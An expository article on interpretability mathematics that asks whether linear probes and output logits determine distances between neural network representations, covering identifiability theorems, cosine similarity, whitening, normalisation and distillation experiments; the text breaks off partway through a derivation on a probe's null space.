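# Whether linear probes and output readouts reveal distance structure in model representation spaces

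## What are distances, linear probes and output readouts in a neural network?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. For each input, a layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations. This list is a vector, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The point is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Because representations are points, researchers describe them in spatial terms, saying, for example, that two concepts are "close" inside a model or that true and false statements are "far apart".

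Claims of this kind require a distance, but the usual evidence for them comes from linear readouts. A linear readout multiplies each entry of a representation by a fixed weight, sums the products and adds a constant. The scores a language model uses to pick its next word (logits) are linear readouts. So are linear probes, which researchers train after the model itself is trained, to predict some property of the input. A readout can work perfectly without determining how far apart two representations are.

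### From representation to logits

Most current language models are transformers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give the standard description. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one. Every layer then has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward block processes each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it, so that if $x^l$ is the vector entering layer $l$, then

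$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{attn}(x^l) + \text{ffn}\big(x^l + \text{attn}(x^l)\big),$$

leaving aside a rescaling step (layer normalisation). The running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel: no processing happens in the stream itself, and a later layer can pick up whatever an earlier one added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. "The representation of a word at layer 12" usually means the residual stream at that word's position after twelve layers.

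After the last layer the model has to turn a vector $h$ into a prediction. It stores one further vector $u_y$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding. The dot product $h \cdot u_y$ (multiply matching entries, then sum) is that token's logit, and the softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot u_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(h \cdot u_{y'})}.$$

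The exponential makes every score positive, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. If one compares two tokens, the denominator cancels. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, work this through for the prompt "He is the", where the next word could be "king" or "queen":

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}).$$

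So the log-odds of two tokens are also a linear readout. If the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are 2, "queen" is about 7.4 times as probable as "king". Only the part of $h$ along $u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}$ affects the log-odds.

Some researchers also apply the unembeddings to earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumes the intermediate vectors share a coordinate system with the final ones, an assumption that tends to hold for the residual stream but is less reliable for the outputs of individual blocks.

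### Linear probes

Logits only score tokens, so anyone who wants to know whether a layer carries the sentiment of a film review, or the position of a city on the globe, has to build a separate readout. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced this method, called linear probing, on image classifiers. They freeze the network, run labelled inputs through it and store the vector $h$ that one layer produces for each input. They then fit a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ so that $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$ matches the labels, by minimising cross-entropy (the average negative log probability that the probe assigns to the correct label). Fitting the probe doesn't alter the network, which is why they compare probes to thermometers. The fitting is also a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

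The score should come from examples outside the probe's training set, since a probe with enough weights can memorise labels. In ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into categories, Alain and Bengio found that the probe's error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last intermediate layer they probed, and almost every layer improved on the one before. When the property is a number, such as a year, the probe is an ordinary linear regression and the usual score is $R^2$, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the variance of the target. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0.

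A high probe score shows that the property is linearly decodable from the layer, but Zhang and colleagues stress that the model may not use it. Neither the probe's training nor its scoring measures the distance between representations.

### Metrics and cosine similarity

A metric is a rule that gives every pair of points a distance, subject to some minimal conditions. The distance is zero when the points coincide and positive otherwise, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). Euclidean distance is the familiar case,

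$$\|a - b\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2},$$

the length of the straight segment between two vectors.

Cosine similarity, $a \cdot b / (\|a\|\,\|b\|)$, is at least as common in this literature as Euclidean distance. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores length and isn't a metric. One minus cosine similarity isn't a metric either, because it can violate the triangle inequality. For directions at 0°, 45° and 90°, it gives a distance of 0.29 for each 45° step but 1 for the direct step from 0° to 90°. The angle itself is a metric on directions. For vectors of length one, $\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$, so cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank pairs identically.

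Raw cosine values are also hard to interpret, and even a value of 0.9 means little without knowing the typical value for random pairs. According to *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), the vectors in transformer language models often lie within a narrow cone, so even unrelated pieces of text have high cosine similarity.

### Order, straight lines and spacing

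*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between them. For example, the values could be the years 1900 to 1999, with the number of years between two dates as the distance. A model assigns each year a vector, and the vectors for successive years trace a curve. Such a curve (or, for features with more dimensions, a surface) is called a representation manifold. The curve can resemble the timeline more or less closely.

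The weakest resemblance is topological, which concerns what connects to what and in which order. For example, 1950 lies between 1949 and 1951, and the curve has two ends and neither crosses itself nor closes into a loop. Stretching and bending change none of this. Linear structure is stronger. It covers which points lie on a straight line, which lines are parallel and which groups a flat plane can separate, so it determines what a linear probe can recover. Metric structure is the strongest because it includes the distances between points, at least up to a choice of unit.

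A made-up example shows how these can differ. Let $t$ increase evenly from 0 for the year 1900 to 1 for 1999, and suppose a network placed each year at one of the following positions in a plane.

| Position of the year | Order of years | $R^2$ of the best linear probe for the year | Distance 1989–1999 divided by distance 1900–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(t,\ 0)$ | correct | 1 | 1.0 |
| $(t^2,\ 0)$ | correct | 0.94 | 18.8 |
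| $(t,\ t^2)$ | correct | 1 | 2.1 |
| $(t,\ 10t^2)$ | correct | 1 | 13.4 |

All four networks place the years in the right order. In the second, the last decade covers almost nineteen times the distance of the first, yet a linear probe still scores 0.94. The last two networks are stronger evidence against inferring distance from a probe, because in both the probe is perfect while reading only the first coordinate and giving the second a weight of zero. Stretching the second axis tenfold keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel, and the same probe still works, but the ratio of the last decade's distance to the first's rises from about 2 to about 13.

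Modell and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, an early language model, where the years were in nearly perfect order but unevenly spaced. They also suggest why a network might bend a timeline. If the vector contains $t^2$ as well as $t$, a later layer can compute any quadratic function of the year with a linear map, which it could not do if the timeline were straight.

Definitions of "linear representation" are usually at the middle level. Lee and colleagues propose counting a property as linearly represented at a layer if some $W$ and $b$ bring the average prediction error below a stated tolerance. Three of the four arrangements meet that standard with no error, and the fourth can meet it if the tolerance is loose enough.

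### Bent curves and curved surfaces

"Non-flat" has two meanings here, with different consequences for distance. If the hundred years are spaced evenly along a semicircle 99 units long, the curve bends within its plane, which is called extrinsic curvature. A string in that shape can be straightened without stretching, so distances along it stay the same. A line has no curvature of its own, called intrinsic curvature, however much it twists through the surrounding space. Features with a single dimension, such as years or counts, can therefore have only extrinsic curvature.

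A sphere has intrinsic curvature, so no flat map can preserve all its distances. If the distance from the North Pole to the equator, measured along the surface, is $q$, then the equator has length $4q$. On a flat sheet, the points at distance $q$ from a centre form a circle of length $2\pi q$, or about $6.3q$, so a flat map cannot preserve both lengths. Mapmakers have to choose which properties to preserve. *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* (2023) gives the example of the Mercator projection, which preserves angles but distorts areas.

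Even a curve with no intrinsic curvature forces a choice of distance, however. The chord distance between two representations is the length of the straight segment between them, which may leave the manifold. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that stays on it. On a circle of radius $R$, two points with geodesic distance $s$ along the arc have chord distance

$$2R \sin\!\left(\frac{s}{2R}\right).$$

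On the semicircle of years, $R$ is about 31.5. Neighbouring years are one unit apart by either measure. From 1900 to 1950 the geodesic distance is 50 and the chord is 44.9, and from 1900 to 1999 the geodesic distance is 99 and the chord is only 63. In the same representation, then, the geodesic distance equals the number of years between two dates, while the chord understates longer gaps. The best linear probe for the year has an $R^2$ of 0.985, but this does not show which measure to use. Bernas and colleagues show more generally that, for short distances, the squared chord is less than the squared geodesic distance $r^2$ by about $\kappa r^4/12$, where $\kappa$ measures how sharply the manifold bends in that direction and equals $1/R^2$ on a circle.

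A linear probe depends on the coordinates of the surrounding space, so it works with chords, the straight-line distances between points. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) derives the effect on a probe that separates two noisy clusters on a sphere. In simulations with known curvature, moving the clusters further apart along the surface raises the probe's accuracy only up to a ceiling, whereas in a flat space accuracy keeps improving with the same separation. A real model need not resemble these idealised spheres, but a mediocre probe score is still compatible with a large geodesic distance.

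### Claims that rest on a distance

Claims that a network contains a "world model", an internal map of the situation it deals with, often rest on linear probes. Lee and colleagues list probes that recover the latitude and longitude of places from the language model Llama 2. They also describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and co-workers on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62–75% of the time, and probes for whether the piece belonged to "me" or to "you" reached 99%. These results are good reason to think that the information is there in linear form. Calling it a map also suggests that cities near each other on the globe are near each other in the model. But accurate coordinates from a probe only show that the distances between the probe's outputs are right, and the distances between the model's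 own representations may differ. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) make this point about image models. A high probe score is consistent with both a flat plane lined up with the probed factors and a curved surface that bends away in directions the probe ignores.

Claims about how similar concepts are usually rely on cosines, either between representations or between the weight vectors of probes. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares the weight vectors of probes for a numerical quantity that varies between 300 and 700. Their cosines give a simple geometry dominated by a few directions, but the same model's representations lie on a highly curved manifold. A claim that two values are close could therefore refer to either geometry.

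Steering means adding a multiple $\alpha$ of some direction $v$ to a representation in order to change the model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues show that this raises the readout along $v$ by $\alpha\|v\|^2$. Whether it moves the representation slightly or far from anything the model normally computes depends on the distance used, and papers rarely specify one. This matters more as the literature grows. Lee and colleagues counted 149 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2024, and 447 in 2025. Modell and colleagues call the meaning of distance in representation space an open question.

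Part of the question can be stated precisely. Suppose we record the values of some linear readouts (all the logits, a set of probes, or both) for every input in a collection. Given only these readouts, which distances are the same in every assignment of vectors to inputs that fits them? More than one assignment can fit. At the very least, as Elhage and colleagues observe, one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that acts on it, without changing the model's behaviour. A rotation preserves Euclidean distances, but other changes of coordinates can alter them.

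## Which different representations produce the same outputs?

If two language models of the same width assign the same probability to every next token after every text, then an invertible linear map turns the final-layer representations of one into those of the other, under a condition that models with large vocabularies usually meet. This can be any invertible linear map, including one that moves near neighbours far apart. The outputs therefore determine the linear structure of the final layer but not most of its distances.

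### The linear identifiability theorem

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for models that compute probabilities by applying softmax to dot products, including GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers. Their version has one matrix for the representations and another for the unembeddings. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, state a tighter version in which the first matrix determines the second.

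Let the first model give text $x$ the final representation $h(x)$, with $m$ entries, and give token $y$ the unembedding $u_y$. Write $h'(x)$ and $u'_y$ for the second model. As with "king" and "queen", the log-odds of two tokens equal the dot product of the representation with the difference between their unembeddings. So pick a reference token $y_0$ and let $d_y = u_y - u_{y_0}$. If the two models agree on all probabilities, they agree on all log-odds:

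$$h(x) \cdot d_y = h'(x) \cdot d'_y \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } y.$$

Now choose $m$ tokens whose difference vectors $d_y$ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Make these vectors the columns of a square matrix $L$, and the second model's vectors for the same tokens the columns of $L'$. The $m$ equations become

$$L^\top h(x) = L'^\top h'(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad h(x) = L^{-\top} L'^\top h'(x).$$

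The matrix $L^{-\top} L'^\top$ contains no $x$, so it links the two models on every text. It is also invertible, provided the vectors $h(x)$ fill all $m$ dimensions, because a matrix that flattened a dimension could not produce them. Call its inverse $A$. Then $h'(x) = A\,h(x)$, and putting this back into the log-odds equation gives $h(x)\cdot d_y = h(x) \cdot A^\top d'_y$ for every text. Since the $h(x)$ fill the space, the two vectors on the right of the dots must be equal, and

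$$h'(x) = A\,h(x), \qquad d'_y = A^{-\top} d_y .$$

Conversely, every invertible $A$ gives a model with the same outputs, because $(Ah)\cdot(A^{-\top}d) = h \cdot d$. The theorem concerns differences between unembeddings because adding one fixed vector to all of them changes every logit for a text by the same amount, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

Adding the outputs of linear probes to the full set of logits does not narrow the choice of $A$, however many probes are used. A probe with weights $w$ on the first model gives the same value on every input as a probe with weights $A^{-\top}w$ and the same constant on the second.

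### The diversity condition

The proof relies on the diversity condition, which requires that the unembedding differences span all $m$ dimensions and that the representations do too. The differences can only span $m$ dimensions if there are at least $m+1$ tokens. The smallest GPT-2 model has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions. Roeder and colleagues call the condition mild because randomly initialised vectors violate it with probability zero.

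Image classifiers often violate it. With ten classes, the unembedding differences span at most nine dimensions. If the final layer has 512 dimensions, the representation can vary in at least 503 of them, linearly or nonlinearly, without changing any log-odds. One network could leave these dimensions at zero while another used them to encode a complicated nonlinear function of the background colour.

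*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to such cases and to pairs of models with different widths. It isolates the part of each representation that contributes to the dot products with unembedding differences. Two models have equal outputs exactly when one invertible linear map relates these parts of their representations, another relates the corresponding parts of their unembeddings, and together the maps preserve the dot products. The dimension of this part, called the model's effective complexity, is the same in every model with the same output distribution. The rest of the representation can be distorted arbitrarily without changing the outputs.

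### A worked example

Suppose a two-dimensional final layer has three representations, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and one token vector, measured relative to the reference token. The matrix $A = \text{diag}(4, 0.5)$ stretches the first coordinate of each representation by 4 and halves the second. The token vector is multiplied by the inverse transpose of $A$, $\text{diag}(0.25, 2)$.

| | First model | Second model |
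|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| $b$ | (1, 0) | (4, 0) |
| $c$ | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Token vector | (1, 1) | (0.25, 2) |
| Logits at $a$, $b$, $c$ | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Distance $a$ to $b$ | 1 | 4 |
| Distance $a$ to $c$ | 2 | 1 |
| Distance $b$ to $c$ | 2.24 | 4.12 |

The two models produce identical logits, but the nearest neighbour of $a$ is $b$ in the first model and $c$ in the second. A claim that the network treats $a$ as more similar to $b$ than to $c$ would be true only of the first model.

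The example works with any triangle, because some invertible linear map, plus a shift, turns any triangle into any other, and the shift doesn't affect distances. In $m$ dimensions, such a map and shift can likewise turn any $m+1$ points in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on) into any other $m+1$ such points. A version of GPT-2 small with unchanged outputs could therefore place 769 representations in general position at equal distances from one another.

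With more points, the freedom has a limit. After the change of coordinates, the squared distance between $p$ and $q$ is

$$\|A(p-q)\|^2 = (p-q)^\top G\,(p-q), \qquad G = A^\top A,$$

so the matrix $G$ settles all distances at once. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, count the free numbers that remain once one discounts rotations and the overall unit: $m(m+1)/2 - 1$. That is 2 in a plane and 295,295 in 768 dimensions. Someone who wants to get from outputs to distances has to supply these numbers from somewhere else.

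### What all equivalent models share

Any invertible linear map preserves linear structure (straight lines, parallel lines, and groups that a flat plane can separate), as the tenfold stretch of the made-up timeline did. It also preserves midpoints, because $A\frac{p+q}{2} = \frac{Ap + Aq}{2}$, and more generally the ratio of two lengths on the same line or on parallel lines. If the representation of 1950 lies exactly halfway between those of 1900 and 2000 in one model, it does so in every equivalent model. The representations in equivalent models also span the same number of dimensions.

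Euclidean distances, angles, cosines and nearest neighbours can all change. The ratio between the lengths of two non-parallel vectors can take any positive value, depending on $A$.

The shared properties can all be restated in terms of output probabilities. Marconato and colleagues show this for parallelism. The vector from "easy" to "easiest" in the unembeddings is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest" exactly when the log-odds of the first pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the second pair after every text. (Without the diversity condition, this applies only to the components that affect the outputs, and the full vectors may not be parallel.) They prove a similar result for some probes. Suppose a model is asked "Is the text written in English?" after a passage, and a linear probe on the passage alone can reproduce its answer. Under diversity, a linear probe can then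 do the same in every model with the same outputs.

One kind of distance does survive. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the representations over some set of inputs, which records how much they vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. The whitened distance, also called the Mahalanobis distance, measures each gap in units of the data's own spread. Its square is $(p-q)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (p-q)$. The map turns $p-q$ into $A(p-q)$ and $\Sigma$ into $A\Sigma A^\top$, so everything cancels:

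$$(p-q)^\top A^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} A\,(p-q) = (p-q)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(p-q).$$

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) suggests reporting representation geometry in whitened coordinates for this reason. But the result depends on the inputs as well as the model. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the whole data set, each pair is $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$ apart after whitening, in both models, because whitening turns every triangle into an equilateral one. Whitening also makes any $m+1$ points in general position equidistant, and does so for fewer points if one uses a pseudo-inverse for $\Sigma$. Whitening a few hundred concept vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions would therefore usually make every concept equally far from every other. To avoid this, the covariance has to be estimated from many more inputs than there are dimensions.

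Whitening also magnifies directions in which the data hardly vary. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Cain found variances between about 0.015 and 36.6 along the principal directions. Whitening stretches the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest, and the weakest may contain little except noise. So although equivalent models have the same whitened distances, the choice to measure distance this way still needs its own justification.

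### Cosine similarity under rescaling

This freedom affects recommender systems. Such a system gives each user and each item, such as a film, a vector, and training adjusts the vectors until their dot products predict which users choose which items. Engineers then often compare items by cosine similarity, although the training only concerned dot products. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) solves two simple linear versions of such a system exactly.

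In one version, training penalises the size of the product of the two factor matrices. Multiplying any coordinate of the user vectors by a nonzero number and dividing the same coordinate of the item vectors by it then leaves the solution exactly as good, but changes the cosines. When there are as many dimensions as items, one choice of scaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero, so every item is similar only to itself. Another makes the cosines between users the same as in the raw data, as if there had been no learning. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, using 50 dimensions, and found that three reasonable choices of scaling gave very different similarities between items.

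Carrington and colleagues had made the same point about word embeddings, the vectors that methods such as word2vec and GloVe assign to words. The training objective depends only on the product of a matrix of word vectors and a matrix of context vectors, so applying any invertible matrix to the word vectors and its inverse to the context vectors gives an equally good solution. The usual tests of word similarity use cosines, which stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. One embedding may therefore beat another on a similarity test because of an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions. They point out that people who use the popular trick of multiplying the word vectors by a tuned power of the singular values are only searching a small part of this set of solutions for a high score.

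In trained neural networks, Cain inserted an invertible matrix after a hidden layer and its inverse before the classifier that uses the layer's output. In the digit network, no logit moved by more than about 0.000015 and every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two representations changed by 0.13 on average. He also listed each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change, and divided the number of neighbours shared by the two lists by the number of distinct neighbours across both. The average was 0.72, which corresponds to about 16% of neighbours changing, or eight to nine of the ten staying the same, rather than the 28% Cain reports. In a small image classifier, a matrix whose largest stretch was 20 times its smallest changed the nearest neighbour of more than a third of inputs.

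These experiments confirm the algebra and measure the size of the effect. They don't show that training would ever produce such a stretched version by itself.

### What weight decay and normalisation change

There is a good reply to all this. Training concerns more than the outputs, and some of its other ingredients do depend on $A$.

Weight decay, the simplest case, adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights. In the worked example, the squared length of the token vector rises from 2 to about 4.06, and the two versions have different penalties despite having the same outputs. In the other linear model that Steck and colleagues solved, training penalises user vectors and item vectors separately. The solutions can then differ only by rotations and reflections, so the cosines are unique. Carrington and colleagues describe a similar remedy for word embeddings.

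This penalty selects a unique set of cosines, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity in meaning. In a deep network, the penalty applies to the weights of many layers and not directly to the representations, so how the representations are stretched depends on the details of the training. Steck and colleagues expect cosines to be at least as opaque in deep networks.

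*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) proposes normalisation as the remedy. It argues that if training forces every vector to have length one, the coordinates cannot be rescaled, so cosines are safe. The proof has a gap. Suppose the four vectors are $(\pm 1, \pm 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and we multiply the first coordinate by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$. All four still have length one, but the cosine between $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ changes from 0 to 0.5.

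Counting equations repairs the argument. A linear map $A$ keeps the length of $v$ exactly when $v^\top (G - I)\,v = 0$, where $G = A^\top A$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each vector whose length is kept gives one linear equation in the $m(m+1)/2$ independent entries of $G - I$. With that many sufficiently varied vectors, the only solution is $G = I$, so $A$ must be a rotation or reflection. In 768 dimensions this takes 295,296 vectors, which is not many for a language model, since every position in every text supplies one.

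How much of this applies to a transformer depends on where in the model one reads the vector. Many language models apply RMSNorm just before the unembedding. RMSNorm divides the residual-stream vector $z$ by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain.

- Before RMSNorm, the length of $z$ has no effect on the output. Each text's vector could have any length, so Euclidean distances between these vectors are even less determined than the theorem suggests.
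- After the division but before the gains, every vector has length $\sqrt{m}$. The counting argument applies, so among models that end in this way, equal outputs do fix distances and cosines, given the diversity condition and enough varied inputs.
- After the gains, the freedom to rescale coordinates is back. Multiplying two gains by 4 and 0.5, and the matching entries of every unembedding by 0.25 and 2, reproduces the worked example inside an ordinary transformer. The exception is a model that uses the same table of vectors for input and output, where changing the unembeddings would change the inputs too.

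RMSNorm also explains why one can rotate the residual stream without changing the outputs, as Elhage and colleagues observed, but not stretch it. A rotation keeps the length of $z$, so it passes through the division unchanged, and the next matrix can absorb it along with the gains. If one stretches $z$ by $A$ and undoes the stretch after the division, the logits are multiplied by $\|z\|/\|Az\|$. With $A = \text{diag}(4, 0.5)$, they shrink to a quarter for $z = (1,0)$ and double for $z = (0,1)$. This changes the token probabilities at each position but keeps the tokens in the same order.

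The reply is therefore right about one particular vector, and stronger there than its critics allow. But it holds only when the outputs are exactly equal. If the vectors lie in a narrow cone, as Bernas and colleagues report, a stretch at right angles to the cone's axis barely changes their lengths, so two models whose outputs differ only slightly could still differ by such a stretch. The argument also depends on knowing the architecture, because a model without the normalisation could have the same outputs and different cosines.

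### Earlier layers

The theorem covers only the final layer. Its proof assumes that log-odds are linear in the representation, which isn't true at earlier layers because further attention and feed-forward blocks come before the output. Two networks with identical outputs could represent a quantity $t$ at layer 5 as $t$ in one and $t^3$ in the other, with later layers compensating for the difference. No linear map relates these two representations. Roeder and colleagues therefore describe the earlier layers of GPT-2 as not necessarily identifiable.

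Cain's inserted matrices show that when the next operation is linear, a hidden layer's representation can be changed at least by any invertible linear map without affecting the outputs. His networks had no residual stream or normalisation, and he leaves open whether the same holds for transformers. A transformer's fixed architecture rules out some of these changes. RMSNorm, for example, rules out stretches. These constraints limit how a given network can be rewritten layer by layer, but they don't guarantee that two separately trained networks with the same outputs have related geometries in their middle layers.

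### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained models never agree exactly, so the theorem is useful in practice only if models with similar outputs have representations that are nearly linear maps of each other. Roeder and colleagues found encouraging evidence of this using mean canonical correlation analysis (CCA). The method finds a weighted sum of the entries in each model's representations, chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It repeats this for the remaining directions and averages the correlations. A score of 1 means that a linear map links the two sets of representations.

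On a simulated task with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations, two networks with different random starting weights reached the maximum score after about 4,000 training steps. Roeder and colleagues then compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, after reducing each representation to its main directions of variation. The last layers correlated much more strongly between models than the three earlier layers tested, as one would expect from the theorem.

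But similar outputs don't guarantee this. The usual measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p'(y)},$$

averaged here over inputs. Minimising cross-entropy, the standard training loss, amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model. Each token's term has the weight $p(y)$. Two models can disagree by a factor of a million about a very improbable token and the KL divergence will hardly register it, although that token's log-odds count as much as any other's in the proof of the theorem.

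Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* A small example shows how the proof works. In one model, the unembeddings of "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus" lie in that order around the four compass points of a plane, each at distance $\rho$ from the centre. Each text's representation has length one and points towards the token that should come next. In a second model, "dog" and "car" swap positions, and the representations of their texts move with them. This puts "cat" opposite "dog" instead of "car". No linear map connects the two sets of representations. Such a map would have to leave the "cat" and "bus" representations where they are, which forces it to be the identity, but the "dog" representations have moved.

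At $\rho = 10$, each model gives the correct token a probability of 99.99%, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.00045. At $\rho = 20$, the divergence is about 0.00000004, although the representations are unchanged and the length of the difference between the two models' logit vectors has doubled from 14 to 28. Nielsen and colleagues prove more generally that the KL divergence between two models can tend to zero while their representations stay fixed and are not linearly related. So two classifiers can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have quite different representations. Nielsen and colleagues also found this among real classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

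Next-token prediction is probably less extreme than this, since a text often has several plausible continuations and their log-odds affect the KL divergence. Still, most tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary have a probability close to zero at any position.

Their 2026 paper replaces KL divergence with the logit distance. First shift each model's logits so that they average zero for every input, which doesn't alter the probabilities. The squared logit distance $d_{\text{logit}}^2$ is then the squared length of the difference between the two logit vectors, averaged over inputs. It gives improbable tokens the same weight as probable ones. As it goes to zero, mean CCA goes to 1, provided the logits vary in all $m$ directions. Any concept that a linear probe can read in one model also becomes readable in the other. The relation to KL divergence is lopsided:

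$$2\,\text{KL} \;\le\; d_{\text{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\,\text{KL}.$$

The upper bound holds only if neither model ever gives a token a probability below $\tau$, with $\tau$ less than a third. A small logit distance always implies a small KL divergence, but the bound in the other direction is almost useless. For $\tau = 0.00001$, it multiplies the KL divergence by about 53 million, so guaranteeing a squared logit distance below 1 would require a KL divergence below 0.00000002. $\tau$ could not be much larger, since with 50,000 tokens at least one must have a probability of 0.00002 or less. Nielsen and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved much, because its dependence on $\tau$ is tight up to logarithmic factors.

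### The distillation experiments

Distillation trains a "student" network to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The standard method minimises the KL divergence between their outputs, and the theory suggests that such a student may copy the teacher's outputs without copying its representations. Nielsen and colleagues tested this in 2026 by training some students on KL divergence and others on the absolute ($L_1$) or squared ($L_2$) differences between logits. They used three data sets: a synthetic one with two-dimensional inputs and seven labels; CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes; and SUB, generated images of birds in 33 classes. Each SUB image also has one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour, and the teachers were trained to make both class and attribute linearly readable. The results are averages over five teachers with five students each.

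| Data set | Student trained on | Label accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher | Probe accuracy for attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL | 99.9% | 0.58 | – |
| Synthetic | $L_1$ logits | 99.9% | 0.999 | – |
| Synthetic | $L_2$ logits | 99.9% | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 48.0% | 0.52 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | $L_1$ logits | 49.2% | 0.77 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | $L_2$ logits | 49.3% | 0.76 | – |
| SUB | KL | 93% | 0.42 | 6% |
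| SUB | $L_1$ logits | 92% | 0.99 | 75% |
| SUB | $L_2$ logits | 92% | 0.99 | 72% |

The most striking result is on SUB, where the teacher classifies birds with 91% accuracy and a linear probe reads the attribute from its representations with 92%. The KL students classify birds slightly better than the teacher, but a linear probe on their representations gets only 6% of attributes right, compared with 3% for guessing. So similar outputs do not even ensure that a linear probe will work.

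On the synthetic data and SUB, however, the students trained on logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. Some of the gap may therefore come from incomplete KL training rather than from a difference between two equally good imitations. CIFAR-100 doesn't have this problem, and its gap in mean CCA is smaller but still large. The experiments cover only image classifiers and toy data. Nielsen and colleagues name language models as the next step, and they acknowledge that other researchers have found linear similarity between models trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Training may favour this similarity even though the loss doesn't require it.

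Even the best scores in the table don't establish that two models have similar distances, because mean CCA doesn't change when one applies an invertible matrix to either set of representations. The two models in the worked example, where $a$ has different nearest neighbours, would score exactly 1 on any data whose points don't all lie on one line. A student with a score of 0.99 shares nearly all of the teacher's linear structure, but its distances could be quite different.

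Comparing distances requires a measure that changes under stretching. Nielsen and colleagues mention two. Procrustes alignment is unaffected only by rotations and reflections, and centred kernel alignment (CKA) only by these and a change of unit. Nielsen and colleagues also cite Huh and co-workers, who found that inputs' near neighbours overlap more across separately trained models than standard linear measures would suggest. Equal outputs don't require such overlap, so any that occurs must come from the data, the architecture or the training process.

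## What can a successful linear probe leave unseen?

Two models can produce the same outputs even when one's representation space is a stretched version of the other's, so equal outputs don't determine distances. Linear probes can also miss distances even within one model, because a probe responds to only a few of the directions in which a representation can vary. Two inputs with nearly the same probe output can therefore have representations that are any distance apart.

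### The null space of a probe

A linear probe that predicts a single number has one weight vector $w$ and maps a representation $h$ to $w \cdot h + b$. If $v$ is perpendicular to $w$, then $w \cdot (h + v) = w \cdot h$, so moving the representation along $v$ doesn't change the output. All such directions form the probe's null space. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the null space has 4,095 dimensions for a probe that predicts one number and at least 4,084 for a probe that predicts twelve.

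Take two representations $h$ and $h'$ whose probe outputs differ by $\Delta$, and let $n$ be the part of $h - h'$ that lies in the null space. By Pythagoras,

$$\|h - h'\|^2 = \frac{\Delta^2}{\|w\|^2} + \|n\|^2 .$$

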